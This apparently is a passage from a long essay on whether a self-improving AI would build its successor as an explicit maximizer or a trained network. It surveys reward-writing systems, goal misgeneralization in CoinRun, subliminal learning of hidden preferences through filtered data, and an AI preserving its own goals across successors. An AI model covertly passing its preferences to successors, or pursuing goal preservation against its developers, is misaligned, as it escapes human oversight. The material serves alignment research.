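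### Readable code with muddled goals

A faithful translation of a network into code preserves the network's mistakes. If the network had the fruit trader's circular preferences, the code would contain three clear rules with the same cycle. The code would be just as easy to exploit as the network, although the cycle would be easy to find.

Someone would then have to decide what to do about it. Replacing the network's trigonometry with one line of arithmetic is safe because everyone agrees on what addition should give, and a test can confirm that the answers match. There is no such standard for preferences. Any of the three rules could be removed, each choice leaves a different favourite fruit, and nothing in the extracted code shows which rule is the mistake.

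Agent-4 is in this position with far more than three preferences, and reading its own circuits doesn't solve the problem. Agent-5's single goal comes from Agent-4's decision about what to want, and Agent-4 could have written that goal down without extracting anything from its circuits.

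## What if the objective is coded and the rest is trained?

An AI that wants a better successor can combine the two approaches by writing the objective as code and training everything else. The kind of successor this produces depends on where the objective is used. If only the training program uses it, the successor is an ordinary trained network, which may have learned some other goal. If the successor itself uses the objective to pick every action, it is an explicit maximizer, even if nearly everything else in it was trained. In that case the first two premises of the four-step forecast would be true and its conclusion false.

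### AI-written rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and good ones are hard to write. If a robot hand is rewarded only for finishing a task, almost every early attempt gets no reward, so the network has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards for partial progress, mostly by trial and error. In one survey, 89% of responding researchers and practitioners said the rewards they had designed were not the best possible.

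Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave this job to GPT-4:

1. GPT-4 reads the simulator's source code and a short description of the task, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. The reinforcement learning method PPO trains a policy on each one that runs.
3. A score written by people measures how well each policy does the task.
4. GPT-4 gets the best reward function back, with its score and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

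GPT-4 wrote 400 reward functions for each of 29 simulated robot tasks, in five runs of five rounds each. The best ones matched or beat rewards written by experts on 24 of the tasks, and the average improvement was 52%.

One reward that Ma and colleagues print is for turning an object in a robot hand:

reward = 0.5 × rotation reward + 0.3 × distance reward − 0.2 × speed penalty

The rotation reward is high when the object is near its target orientation, and the distance reward is high when a fingertip is near the object. The speed penalty is zero up to a speed of 0.5, and above that it is e^(−5 × (speed − 0.5)). At a speed of 0.6 the penalty is about 0.61, but at 1.5 it is less than 0.01. An object therefore gets a large penalty for spinning slightly too fast and almost none for spinning much too fast, which looks like a mistake. Anyone who can read code can find it in a minute or two.

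Eureka still needs people to write the score in step 3. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having a language model infer the reward from demonstrations. The model compares situations from an expert's attempts with negative examples from random play, and writes code that should give the expert's situations higher values. It then revises the code using the cases the code got wrong. For some tasks, the system also trains a policy on the best version of the code so far and adds that policy's behaviour to the negative examples, which can expose loopholes in the reward.

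On a set of grid puzzles about doors and objects, eight demonstrations per task were enough to produce a coded reward function that separated the two kinds of situation perfectly. Policies trained on this function mostly did as well as policies trained on the true reward, but on one door puzzle they succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for policies trained on the true reward. So a reward function can sort recorded situations perfectly and still produce a poor policy. Sapora and colleagues also expect the method to do badly when the reward must be computed from raw pixels, which is the same obstacle that stops anyone from writing out a definition of a petal.

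### Why the policy may not pursue the reward

In both systems an AI writes an objective down in full, much as Omohundro expected. But the objective remains in the training program, just as a loss does. The simplest kind of reinforcement learning changes the network like this:

change in weights = step size × (reward − expected reward) × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

The update makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. The reward is a number that sets the size and direction of the update, and the policy usually doesn't receive it as an input. A network that learns Breakout this way gets better at tracking the ball because tracking the ball led to points, but it doesn't need to represent points.

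Some AI safety researchers conclude that it is a mistake to assume a trained agent wants reward. Others object that a network could still learn to pursue reward for its own sake. This is more plausible for language models than for game-playing networks, because language models have read about rewards before reinforcement learning starts, and training could strengthen any reasoning they do about how to get reward. The objection is good, but it shows only that reward is one of several goals a network might learn.

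The classic demonstration used CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right, avoids enemies and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

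The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and ran skilfully to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The reward code correctly specified what the researchers wanted, but the network learned a different goal that fitted the training levels equally well.

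A further experiment showed that the network's policy and critic had learned different goals, and neither was the coded objective of reaching the coin. PPO trains the policy together with the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent could have stopped there, but the policy kept it moving right, straight through the wall, in all 114 cases.

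Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Varying the training like this takes little work, but it requires knowing which two goals to tell apart. An AI training a successor for open-ended work would have to guess in advance which features of the world happen to correlate with the successor's reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general problem formally: if two substantially different goals fit the training situations equally well, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

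More recently, researchers have tried to predict which goal a network will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then offered each agent every pair from a set of 24 objects, most of which it had never been trained to reach. The agents' choices were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs that hadn't been used to fit the scores. Shape usually mattered more than colour.

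The agents also kept some of their preference for the first target after the second stage, although the second reward gave them no credit for it. If an AI made its successor by copying itself and training the copy on a new coded reward, some of the old goals would probably survive. However, Brown and Young used small networks in toy mazes, so their results are only indirect evidence about large language models.

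### Searching with a learned model

The other kind of hybrid uses its objective while it runs. DeepMind's AlphaZero combined a hand-coded search and the coded rules of chess, Go or shogi with a network that evaluated positions. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its successor, MuZero, which planned with a model it had learned instead of coded rules.

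MuZero's network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Given a hidden state and a possible action, it predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. It also predicts which actions look promising and how much reward will follow. Ordinary code then runs a tree search like the one in the Connect Four experiments, but uses these predictions in place of written rules. The search also gives higher priority to moves that the network predicts are promising.

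MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. After each one, the search adds up the predicted rewards along the path:

result = first reward + d × second reward + d² × value of everything after that

where the discount *d* makes later rewards count for less. With predicted rewards of 1 and 0, a later value of 10 and a discount of 0.9, the result is 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 10, or 9.1.

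MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set a new record on Atari. But the benefit of search depended on the quality of the learned model. In Go, MuZero kept up with a search that used the true rules, even when both were given 100 times longer per move than in training. In Atari, extra search stopped helping at about 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attributed to a less accurate model.

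MuZero is a borderline case of an explicit maximizer. Its search is coded to look for the largest total reward, but it never uses the real reward, only a network's predictions. AlphaZero's search got the true result from the rules when it reached the end of a game, while MuZero's search uses the network's prediction even there. MuZero therefore maximizes a learned estimate of the coded reward, and that estimate can be wrong. The critic in CoinRun was a learned estimate of this kind, and a search that relied on it would have sent the agent to the wall.

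### Objective-driven AI

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants to keep the objective out of the network. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the design he proposed in 2022. Its cost module combines an intrinsic cost, which the designers fix in advance and training can't change, with a critic that learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The agent chooses actions that minimize intrinsic cost in the long run. Minimizing a cost is the same as maximizing its negative, so this is an explicit maximizer with a trained world model. It also keeps preferences and beliefs separate, as Omohundro said a rational agent would, although here human designers separate them from the start.

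In a 2026 lecture, *World Models*, LeCun describes a system with a task objective, plus guardrail objectives that apply at every step of a plan. To plan a trip from New York to Paris, the top level of the system would minimize the distance to Paris, which gives it the subgoal of getting to the airport. The level below would minimize the distance to the airport, and so on down to individual movements. He advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning except to correct the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted.

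The programme is well funded but at an early stage. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), it had about a dozen staff and no product in early June.

The most developed version so far is probably H-JEPA, from October 2026, by Zhang, Terver and colleagues, with LeCun among them. Users give it a picture of the situation they want. A trained network turns the current picture and the goal picture into lists of numbers, and another predicts how actions would change the current list. The planner then looks for the actions that minimize

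cost = sum of squared differences between the predicted final state and the goal state

The system plans at several levels, and each level passes a subgoal to the one below. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, planning at three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and took less computation. The other control tests were also in simulation. For real robots, Zhang, Terver and colleagues only compared the system's plans with recorded video. All these tasks are much narrower than the general work that language-model agents already do.

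H-JEPA's results also show how much a written objective can depend on learned parts. Suppose a state has two numbers, the robot's position and the pose of its legs, and the planner picks the plan whose end state has the smallest squared distance from the goal, (3, 1). Plan A ends at (2, 1), with the robot one unit short but its legs in the right pose. Plan B ends at (3, 3), with the robot in the right place but its legs in a different pose. The squared distance is 1 for A and 4 for B, so the planner picks A and the robot doesn't arrive. If the network leaves out the leg pose, the same formula gives 1 for A and 0 for B, so the planner picks B. In the maze, H-JEPA's higher levels lost much of the detail about the robot's body but kept its position, and planning at those levels worked better.

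Other researchers have responded to this problem by learning part of the objective. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) moves from a similar formula to a learned cost. The formula averages over 327,680 numbers per image, so every patch counts whether or not it matters to the task. *Traj-LeWM* (2026) keeps the written distance but adds a learned cost for the whole path. Changes like these may improve planning, but they move part of the objective out of readable code and into weights. A planner that learned its whole objective would be in MuZero's position.

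Errors in the world model also cause trouble. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) reports a mismatch between how well a plan scores in the model and whether it succeeds when carried out. As with the written Connect Four rules, a thorough search is likely to reach the places where the model is wrong, and here it will tend to pick plans that the model scores too favorably.

LeCun describes these systems as controllable and safe because designers can write guardrails into them. That seems right for limits on a motor's speed, which a sensor can measure. But a rule about staying a metre away from people depends on a trained network to recognize people, and nobody knows how to write a rule that penalizes being unkind to them.

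### A test for the running system

H-JEPA uses gradients in training to adjust the weights, and again in planning to adjust the actions under consideration while the weights stay fixed. Checking whether any part of a running system searches for the actions that score highest on a fixed, written objective is therefore a better test for an explicit maximizer than checking whether the system uses gradients.

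| System | Does it search while running? | What scores the options? | Explicit maximizer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | no | nothing | no |
| Robot policy trained on a Eureka reward | no | nothing, since the reward stays in the training program | no |
| AlphaZero | yes | the true result where a game ends, learned estimates elsewhere | yes |
| MuZero | yes | learned predictions of reward | borderline |
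| H-JEPA | yes | a written distance between learned states | yes |

A network that had learned to search within its weights would fail this test, though it might be just as single-minded as a system that passed. Langosco and colleagues say their experiments do not demonstrate this kind of learned search.

The test is hardest to apply to a language-model agent whose goal is a sentence in its prompt. Suppose a shop owner tells such an agent to increase the shop's profit. The objective is written down and stays the same while the agent works. Changing the sentence changes the agent's behaviour immediately, without training, as editing a utility function would.

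But no part of the system computes profit. The sentence enters the network with the rest of the text, and the weights determine what effect it has. The agent may write out three plans and choose one, which is a kind of search, but the ranking comes from the network's judgement. That judgement reflects everything else the network learned in training, and it might change if the owner worded the request differently. By this test, the agent is not an explicit maximizer.

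A small change to the scaffold could make the system an explicit maximizer. Suppose the code prompts the model for 20 plans, gets a forecast of revenue and costs for each, subtracts costs from revenue, and carries out the plan with the highest forecast profit. The system now searches for the plan that scores best on a written objective, without any change to its weights. If the code instead has the model grade each plan out of ten and picks the best, the system is more like MuZero, with a written search and a learned objective.

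A language-model agent can write a planner for itself, as Gemini did for the random grids, so LeCun's claim that such agents have no way to imagine the effects of their actions is too strong. Whether the agent and planner together count as an explicit maximizer depends on whether the agent can overrule the planner. If it can, the planner is only a tool, and the network's weights still determine what the agent does. An inspector could start by checking how often the agent departed from the planner's recommendations.

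## Does a trained successor inherit its maker's incoherence?

A trained successor can inherit its maker's incoherence, but it may also end up more or less coherent than its maker. Training can copy the maker's persistent contradictions, average out its random errors, and add inconsistencies that the maker never had.

Premise 3 of the four-step forecast, that training passes on the maker's incoherence or recreates it, combines two claims. The first is that training copies incoherence, so a maker that picks plan A both as the plan to adopt and as the plan to reject will tend to have a successor that does the same. The second is that training creates new incoherence, so the successor will contradict itself somewhere, probably about other things, even if its maker is perfectly consistent.

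### How a maker's traits reach its successor

If an AI copies its own weights and trains the copy further, its successor starts with all of the AI's dispositions and keeps those that the new training doesn't change. An AI can also distil itself into a different network. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes distillation as one of the most widely used techniques in language model development, and a common way to move capabilities from one generation to the next.

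An AI can also influence its successor more loosely, by writing some of the training examples, filtering text that people wrote, or judging which of two answers is better. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that language models already do all of these jobs. In RSI Arena, the agents started from NVIDIA's weights rather than their own, so only the data and the grading could make the new models resemble the agents.

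### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a preference can pass from one model to another through data that seem to have nothing to do with it, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A standing instruction tells a teacher model that it loves cats, and researchers ask it to continue sequences of random-looking numbers.
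2. A filter throws out every reply that contains anything but numbers in the right format.
3. A student model trains on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often says "cat". In the original experiments with number sequences, this worked only if the teacher and student came from the same base model.

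A toy network with two weights shows why the starting point matters. Its output is the first weight times the first input, plus the second weight times the second input. Teacher and student both start with weights (0, 0), and learning to love cats changes the teacher's weights to (1, 1). Suppose the inputs are (2, 1) for the number task and (0, 1) for the question about animals.

On the number task the teacher outputs 3 and the student outputs 0. One gradient step on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.1, adds 0.1 × 3 × (2, 1) to the student's weights, which brings them to (0.6, 0.3). Its output on the animal question rises from 0 to 0.3, closer to the teacher's 1, although the student has never trained on that question. A student that started at (3, −3) would already output 3 on the number task, so the step would not change its weights, and its output on the animal question would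 stay at −3.

Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that their argument assumes a single gradient step from shared starting weights.

Later experiments show that shared starting weights help a lot but aren't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small language models whose developers had varied the random starting weights and the order of the pretraining data separately. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model with no special preference. The table shows how many students named the target animal with a higher probability than any control did, and how much those students' probability typically rose.

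| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| the whole model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The differences were smaller in a second model family, where the median rise was 9.6 points for the same model and between 2 and 4 points otherwise. Even so, an AI that trains a copy of itself should expect to pass on much more than one that distils itself into a newly pretrained network.

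Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect matters much in practice. They mostly used LoRA, a method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights has a million numbers, but its smallest possible add-on (rank 1) has only 2,000. The effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they called it an artefact of LoRA.

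Feng and colleagues found instead that smaller add-ons produced a stronger effect when the step size was adjusted separately for each size of add-on. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a student that could change all its weights did so 3% of the time. More data also strengthened the effect, and with far more sequences, full training transferred the preference too. Their explanation is that a constrained student has to find a simple way to imitate the numbers, and "behave like a model that loves cats" is simple. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all the weights. Since a real successor would train on a great deal of data, it seems unwise to dismiss the effect as a quirk of one method.

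Ordinary text can pass a preference to a wider range of models than numbers can. In a variant that Feng and colleagues call phantom transfer, a teacher that likes, say, the United Kingdom answers everyday requests, and a filter removes every answer that refers to the country. Students from other model families can still pick up the liking. This transfer is less mysterious than transfer through numbers, because people and language models who read the data can often identify traces of the preference that the filter missed.

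A maker can even pass on a preference without writing anything. Another method that Feng and colleagues tested starts with an existing collection of answer pairs, in each of which somebody preferred one answer. It gives each pair a score:

score = log(preferred ÷ rejected, with the instruction) − log(preferred ÷ rejected, without it)

Here "preferred" and "rejected" stand for the probabilities that the teacher would write those answers. If the teacher is four times as likely to write the preferred answer as the rejected one when instructed to love cats, and twice as likely without that instruction, the score is log 4 − log 2, or about 0.69. Training a student on only the highest-scoring pairs can give it the teacher's preference, even though other people wrote all the text. An AI that only selects its successor's training data could influence it in the same way.

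### From preferences to contradictions

None of these experiments directly tests premise 3, because in all of them the teacher had one simple liking, which isn't an inconsistency. A direct test needs a teacher with contradictory preferences, such as the fruit trader's cycle. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also notes that studies of this kind can't tell whether the student acquires the teacher's preference or only the concept, in which case it would mention cats more often without favouring them.

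Nief and colleagues show that copying a consistent preference can produce an inconsistent student, whose preference depends on the name it is given. They trained students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, under a standing instruction that began "You are ChatGPT". When asked about animals under the same instruction, the students mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of their answers. Under an instruction that began "You are Qwen", the same students mentioned wolves in 0.9% of their answers, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

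Training can also make a consistent model inconsistent without any teacher's quirk to copy. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, wrote 175 questions that were meant to leave no excuse for contradictory answers, because each has one clear reading and either high stakes or an obvious right answer. They asked each model every question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the 20 answers into groups that a single sincere speaker could not hold together. The spread of answers is the entropy

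H = −(sum over groups of p × log p)

where *p* is the share of answers in a group. Raising *e* to the power *H* turns this into an effective number of positions, which is 1 if all 20 answers agree and 2 if they split evenly into two groups.

Sixteen commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions. One of them, GPT-4.1, gave the same account of itself all 20 times it was asked who it was. Graham and colleagues also tested versions of GPT-4.1 trained further on narrow material. The version trained on code with hidden security flaws gave five incompatible accounts of who it was and averaged about 2.4 positions over all the questions. This successor started from the weights of a consistent model, and narrow training made it incoherent.

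The worst two of these models also became clearly worse at arithmetic, so some of their contradictions may come from general damage. Several others lost no measurable ability but still contradicted themselves more than the original. Mixing an equal amount of ordinary material into each of two narrow training sets produced models as consistent as GPT-4.1, so the problem seems avoidable. Laboratories post-train their assistants on broad mixtures, which may partly explain why the commercial models did so well.

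### Incoherence as a share of error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether future AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by doing something different and senseless each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model outputs 10 half the time and 14 the other half. Its average is 12, so the squared bias is 4. Every answer is 2 away from that average, so the variance is also 4. The paper defines incoherence as variance divided by total error, which here is 4 ÷ 8, or 50%. Incoherence would be 0% if the model always output 12, and 100% if it output 8 half the time and 12 the other half.

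In most of their experiments, Hägele and colleagues adapted this formula to multiple-choice questions and to programming tasks scored by automatic tests. Their clearest finding is that incoherence rises as a model reasons longer or takes more actions. This held for Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family.

Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the Anthropic researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent than the shorter ones but about equally accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions could explain this: a long argument can make more of the answer choices look plausible than a short one can, whichever model writes it.

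As Qwen3 models got bigger, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the increase was noisy.

A network trained to imitate an explicit maximizer can be incoherent even when the maximizer is not. Hägele and colleagues wrote an ordinary program that minimizes a simple mathematical function step by step, and trained networks to imitate its steps. The program was about as coherent as a teacher can be, since it followed one fixed rule towards one written objective, but the networks still developed variance of their own. As the networks got bigger, their bias and variance both shrank, but bias shrank much faster, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

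In *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM objects that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments on size. He also objects to the measure, because a model with a variance of 0.001 and a far smaller squared error from bias would count as almost completely incoherent even though it would hardly ever go wrong. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that such a model would still be preferable to one with consistent errors, because its rare failures would be less likely to combine into a plan. He apologised for sloppy wording in the accompanying blog post and revised it, but stood by the result on reasoning length.

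Graham and colleagues found a more specific problem. When a model gives a single letter as its answer, the measure comes out at roughly

incoherence = answers that differ from the model's most common answer ÷ wrong answers

If a model gives the right answer eight times out of nine, its one wrong answer is also the only one that differs from the rest, so it scores 1 ÷ 1, or 1, the maximum. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once also has one answer that differs, but it has eight wrong answers, so it scores 1 ÷ 8, or 0.125. The measure can therefore rise as a model gets more accurate, even if the model contradicts itself less often.

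They then reanalysed the paper's data with four simpler measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest questions, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of three model families. Larger models seem to contradict themselves less, even where a greater share of their remaining mistakes are inconsistent. Premise 3 is about how much a successor will contradict itself, so these four measures matter more to it than that share does.

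### Do preferences get more consistent with scale?

Those tests have right answers, but an agent can be good at general-knowledge questions and still have muddled preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested preferences directly. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and made 23 language models choose between pairs of them. For each model they then looked for the utility function that best fitted its choices. Each outcome gets an average utility and a variance, and the predicted probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

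Φ((average of *x* − average of *y*) / √(variance of *x* + variance of *y*))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

The fit improved steadily as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the fruit trader's. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. If this trend continued, each generation of trained successors would behave more like Omohundro's rational agent, without anyone writing down its utility function.

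Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' preferences became more alike as the models got larger, even across companies, which they attribute to overlapping pretraining data. A successor could share its maker's odd preferences just because both learned from similar data, so a test for inheritance would also need to compare the successor with unrelated models.

Critics have questioned how much the fitted utility functions mean. One objection is that the models had to choose, even if they had no preference. Graham and colleagues mention a study in which GPT-4o could say that it had no preference between citizens of different nations, and did so every time. Another objection is that a utility function that fits one set of choices may not predict other behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings that predicted about 94% of seven models' further choices,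 but the models' stated preferences did not predict how they behaved on real tasks.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar used a stricter test in *Incoherent Values?* (2026). They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should prefer an improved version at least as often. They had each model compare all seven versions with the same alternative, and counted it as consistent only if its preference never fell from one version to the next.

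Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 41% of these comparisons and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54%. With reasoning, they passed 59% and 74%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that companies may produce small models by distillation, which may make them more coherent than the models they learn from. That would be a direct counterexample to premise 3. But the study doesn't establish how OpenAI made GPT-5.4 Mini, and one pair of models is weak evidence. The test is also strict, since one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure.

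Models' numerical answers are also inconsistent. If a model judges that a traveller would pay $200 for one flight and $150 for another, it should also judge that swapping the worse for the better is worth $50. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran such checks on six models, using flights, apartments and hotels, and found large discrepancies that no single utility function could explain. The models were judging what a person would want, so the results are weaker evidence about any preferences the models themselves may have.

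Even on easy questions, a high score on single tries can hide inconsistency. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are random slips, it will be right five times in a row only about 86% of the time. Its mistakes may instead depend on the question's wording, and training removes those less easily than random slips. Graham and colleagues asked their models 20 factual questions in three framings each, for example neutrally, with the offer of a tip and with a threat. Where a model's answers varied noticeably, most of the variation was among answers to the same framing, which looks more like random slips.

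### What averaging removes

Suppose the model that outputs 10 half the time and 14 half the time, when the right answer is 10, generates the training data for its successor. A language model learns to reproduce the spread of its training answers as well as their average. Suppose also that the successor's training adds a variance of 1, unrelated to the maker's.

If the maker records one attempt per example, the successor inherits all of the maker's variance. If the maker instead records the average of 16 attempts at each question, the variance of the recorded answers falls from 4 to 4 ÷ 16, or 0.25.

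| | Squared bias | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Successor trained on single answers | 4 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 56% |
| Successor trained on averages of 16 | 4 | 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 | 24% |

The successor trained on averages is much more coherent than its maker, although both are trained networks and every example came from the maker. Its answers still centre on 12, so it makes the same error more consistently. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this effect of averaging on a real model, o4-mini. When they averaged its answers to science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, up to 32, and the bias stayed the same.

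Averaging doesn't remove contradictions that depend on the situation, and it can make them worse. Suppose the maker picks plan A 80% of the time when asked which plan to adopt, and also 80% of the time when asked which to reject. In single attempts, it contradicts itself in this way 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the time. If it instead takes a majority vote of 15 attempts on each question, plan A wins each vote more than 99% of the time, so the contradiction appears in about 99% of cases in the training data. A successor trained on these data learns to contradict itself almost every time.

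Real preference cycles often seem to be stable in this way. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models thousands of paired questions, including which of two people a runaway car should hit. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Across the tasks, the cycles were too frequent and too regular to be random noise around one ranking, even when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the options fixed.

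One proposal is that a model's choices often mix several rankings, each internally consistent, perhaps because the model learned from millions of authors who disagreed. One ranking was enough to describe the choices in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, but most of the others needed about two or more.

A mixture like this could turn a maker with no cycle in any single run into the parent of a fruit trader. Suppose it ranks the fruits differently from run to run, with each of these orders equally common:

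- apples, pears, quinces
- pears, quinces, apples
- quinces, apples, pears

Apples beat pears in two of the three orders, pears beat quinces in two, and quinces beat apples in two. If the maker asks itself about each pair many times and trains its successor on the majority answers, the successor will prefer apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. To avoid this, the maker would have to settle on a single ranking before writing the training data, which is possible in principle. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new situations.

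### Over many generations

If each generation added a variance of 1 and left the bias unchanged, training on single answers from the previous generation would raise the variance from the maker's 4 to 14 after ten generations, and incoherence would reach 78%. If each generation trained on averages of 16 answers instead, the variance would settle at about 1.07 and incoherence at about 21%. Both calculations are simplistic, since a real successor would also learn from other sources and might acquire new biases. But they show that the way a maker prepares the data can determine whether its line of successors gets steadily less coherent or stays fairly coherent, even with the same kind of network.

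Selection also matters, because an AI or a company will usually train several candidates and keep the best. On long tasks, even rare random mistakes often cause failure. An agent that makes a fatal mistake in 1% of its steps finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that does so in 0.1% of its steps finishes 90% of the time. Choosing successors by their success on long tasks should therefore reduce variance, even if nobody is aiming for coherence. A developer could also select for coherence deliberately, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their test as a reward in training.

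Selecting successors by popularity could have the opposite effect. Someone who votes on one conversation can't see what the model told other people, so a successor that agreed with each user might win many votes while contradicting itself from one user to the next. Graham and colleagues cite earlier research that found models already shift their answers when a user volunteers an opinion.

Premise 3 is therefore too strong as a general rule. A trained successor can be much more coherent than its maker, though whether its maker would want that is a separate question. The best evidence on model size suggests that more capable networks contradict themselves less on questions with right answers, but the evidence on preferences is more mixed. Contradictions that depend on wording or context are the most likely to last, because averaging doesn't remove them and selection does only if somebody compares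 the successor's answers across contexts.

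## Which route would a self-improving AI have reason to choose?

An AI that cares about its own goals has good reason to write an explicit maximizer only if it can specify those goals and the program can compete with trained networks. Current AI systems seem to meet neither condition for a general-purpose successor, so training is probably the better choice for now. An AI that plans many generations ahead could have more reason to write a maximizer, because the risks of imperfect training accumulate over generations.

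*Successor alignment* (edited by elifland and niplav) defines the AI's problem as building more capable AIs that are aligned to it. Words like "want" and "fear" can be shorthand here. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2024) points out that the arguments need only an AI that acts as if it had such states.

### Proving that a rewrite is safe

Early theorists favoured written objectives partly because such objectives are easy to preserve. A program can copy a utility function character by character and compare the copy with the original. It can also reason about the function, and perhaps prove that changing the rest of its code would lead to a higher score.

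Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, based a whole design on such proofs. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and the utility function, which is typically

utility = expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life

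The machine improves itself in three steps:

1. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the code, along with attempted proofs about them.
2. It checks whether any proof shows that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone.
3. If one does, the machine carries out the rewrite, which can replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

"Leaving the code alone" includes continuing to look for better rewrites. Suppose one rewrite would speed up the problem solver but delete the proof searcher, giving a lifetime utility of 105. Waiting would let the machine find a rewrite that gives 110. If its axioms are true, the machine can't prove that the first rewrite would give more utility than waiting, so it waits.

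The machine can even rewrite its utility function, but only after proving that the change is useful by the standards of the current one. A new function that gave huge rewards for nothing would fail this test. This requirement is close to ideal for an AI that wants to keep its goals.

However, a Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement that it can't prove useful, no matter how large. Some true statements have no proof from a given set of axioms, and a real machine would run out of time before finding many of the proofs that exist. Computers have become much better at finding proofs since 2003, but nobody knows how to write axioms that describe the behaviour of customers or courts precisely enough to prove a theorem about an AI's total reward. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 avoids the problem by testing each rewrite instead of requiring a proof.

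If testing leaves each modification with a small independent risk of corrupting the AI's goals, the risks accumulate. At a risk of 1% per change, the goals have only about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 changes. This problem led Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, to look for something like proof. If a proof's axioms are true, the thousandth proven change is as safe as the first.

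### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

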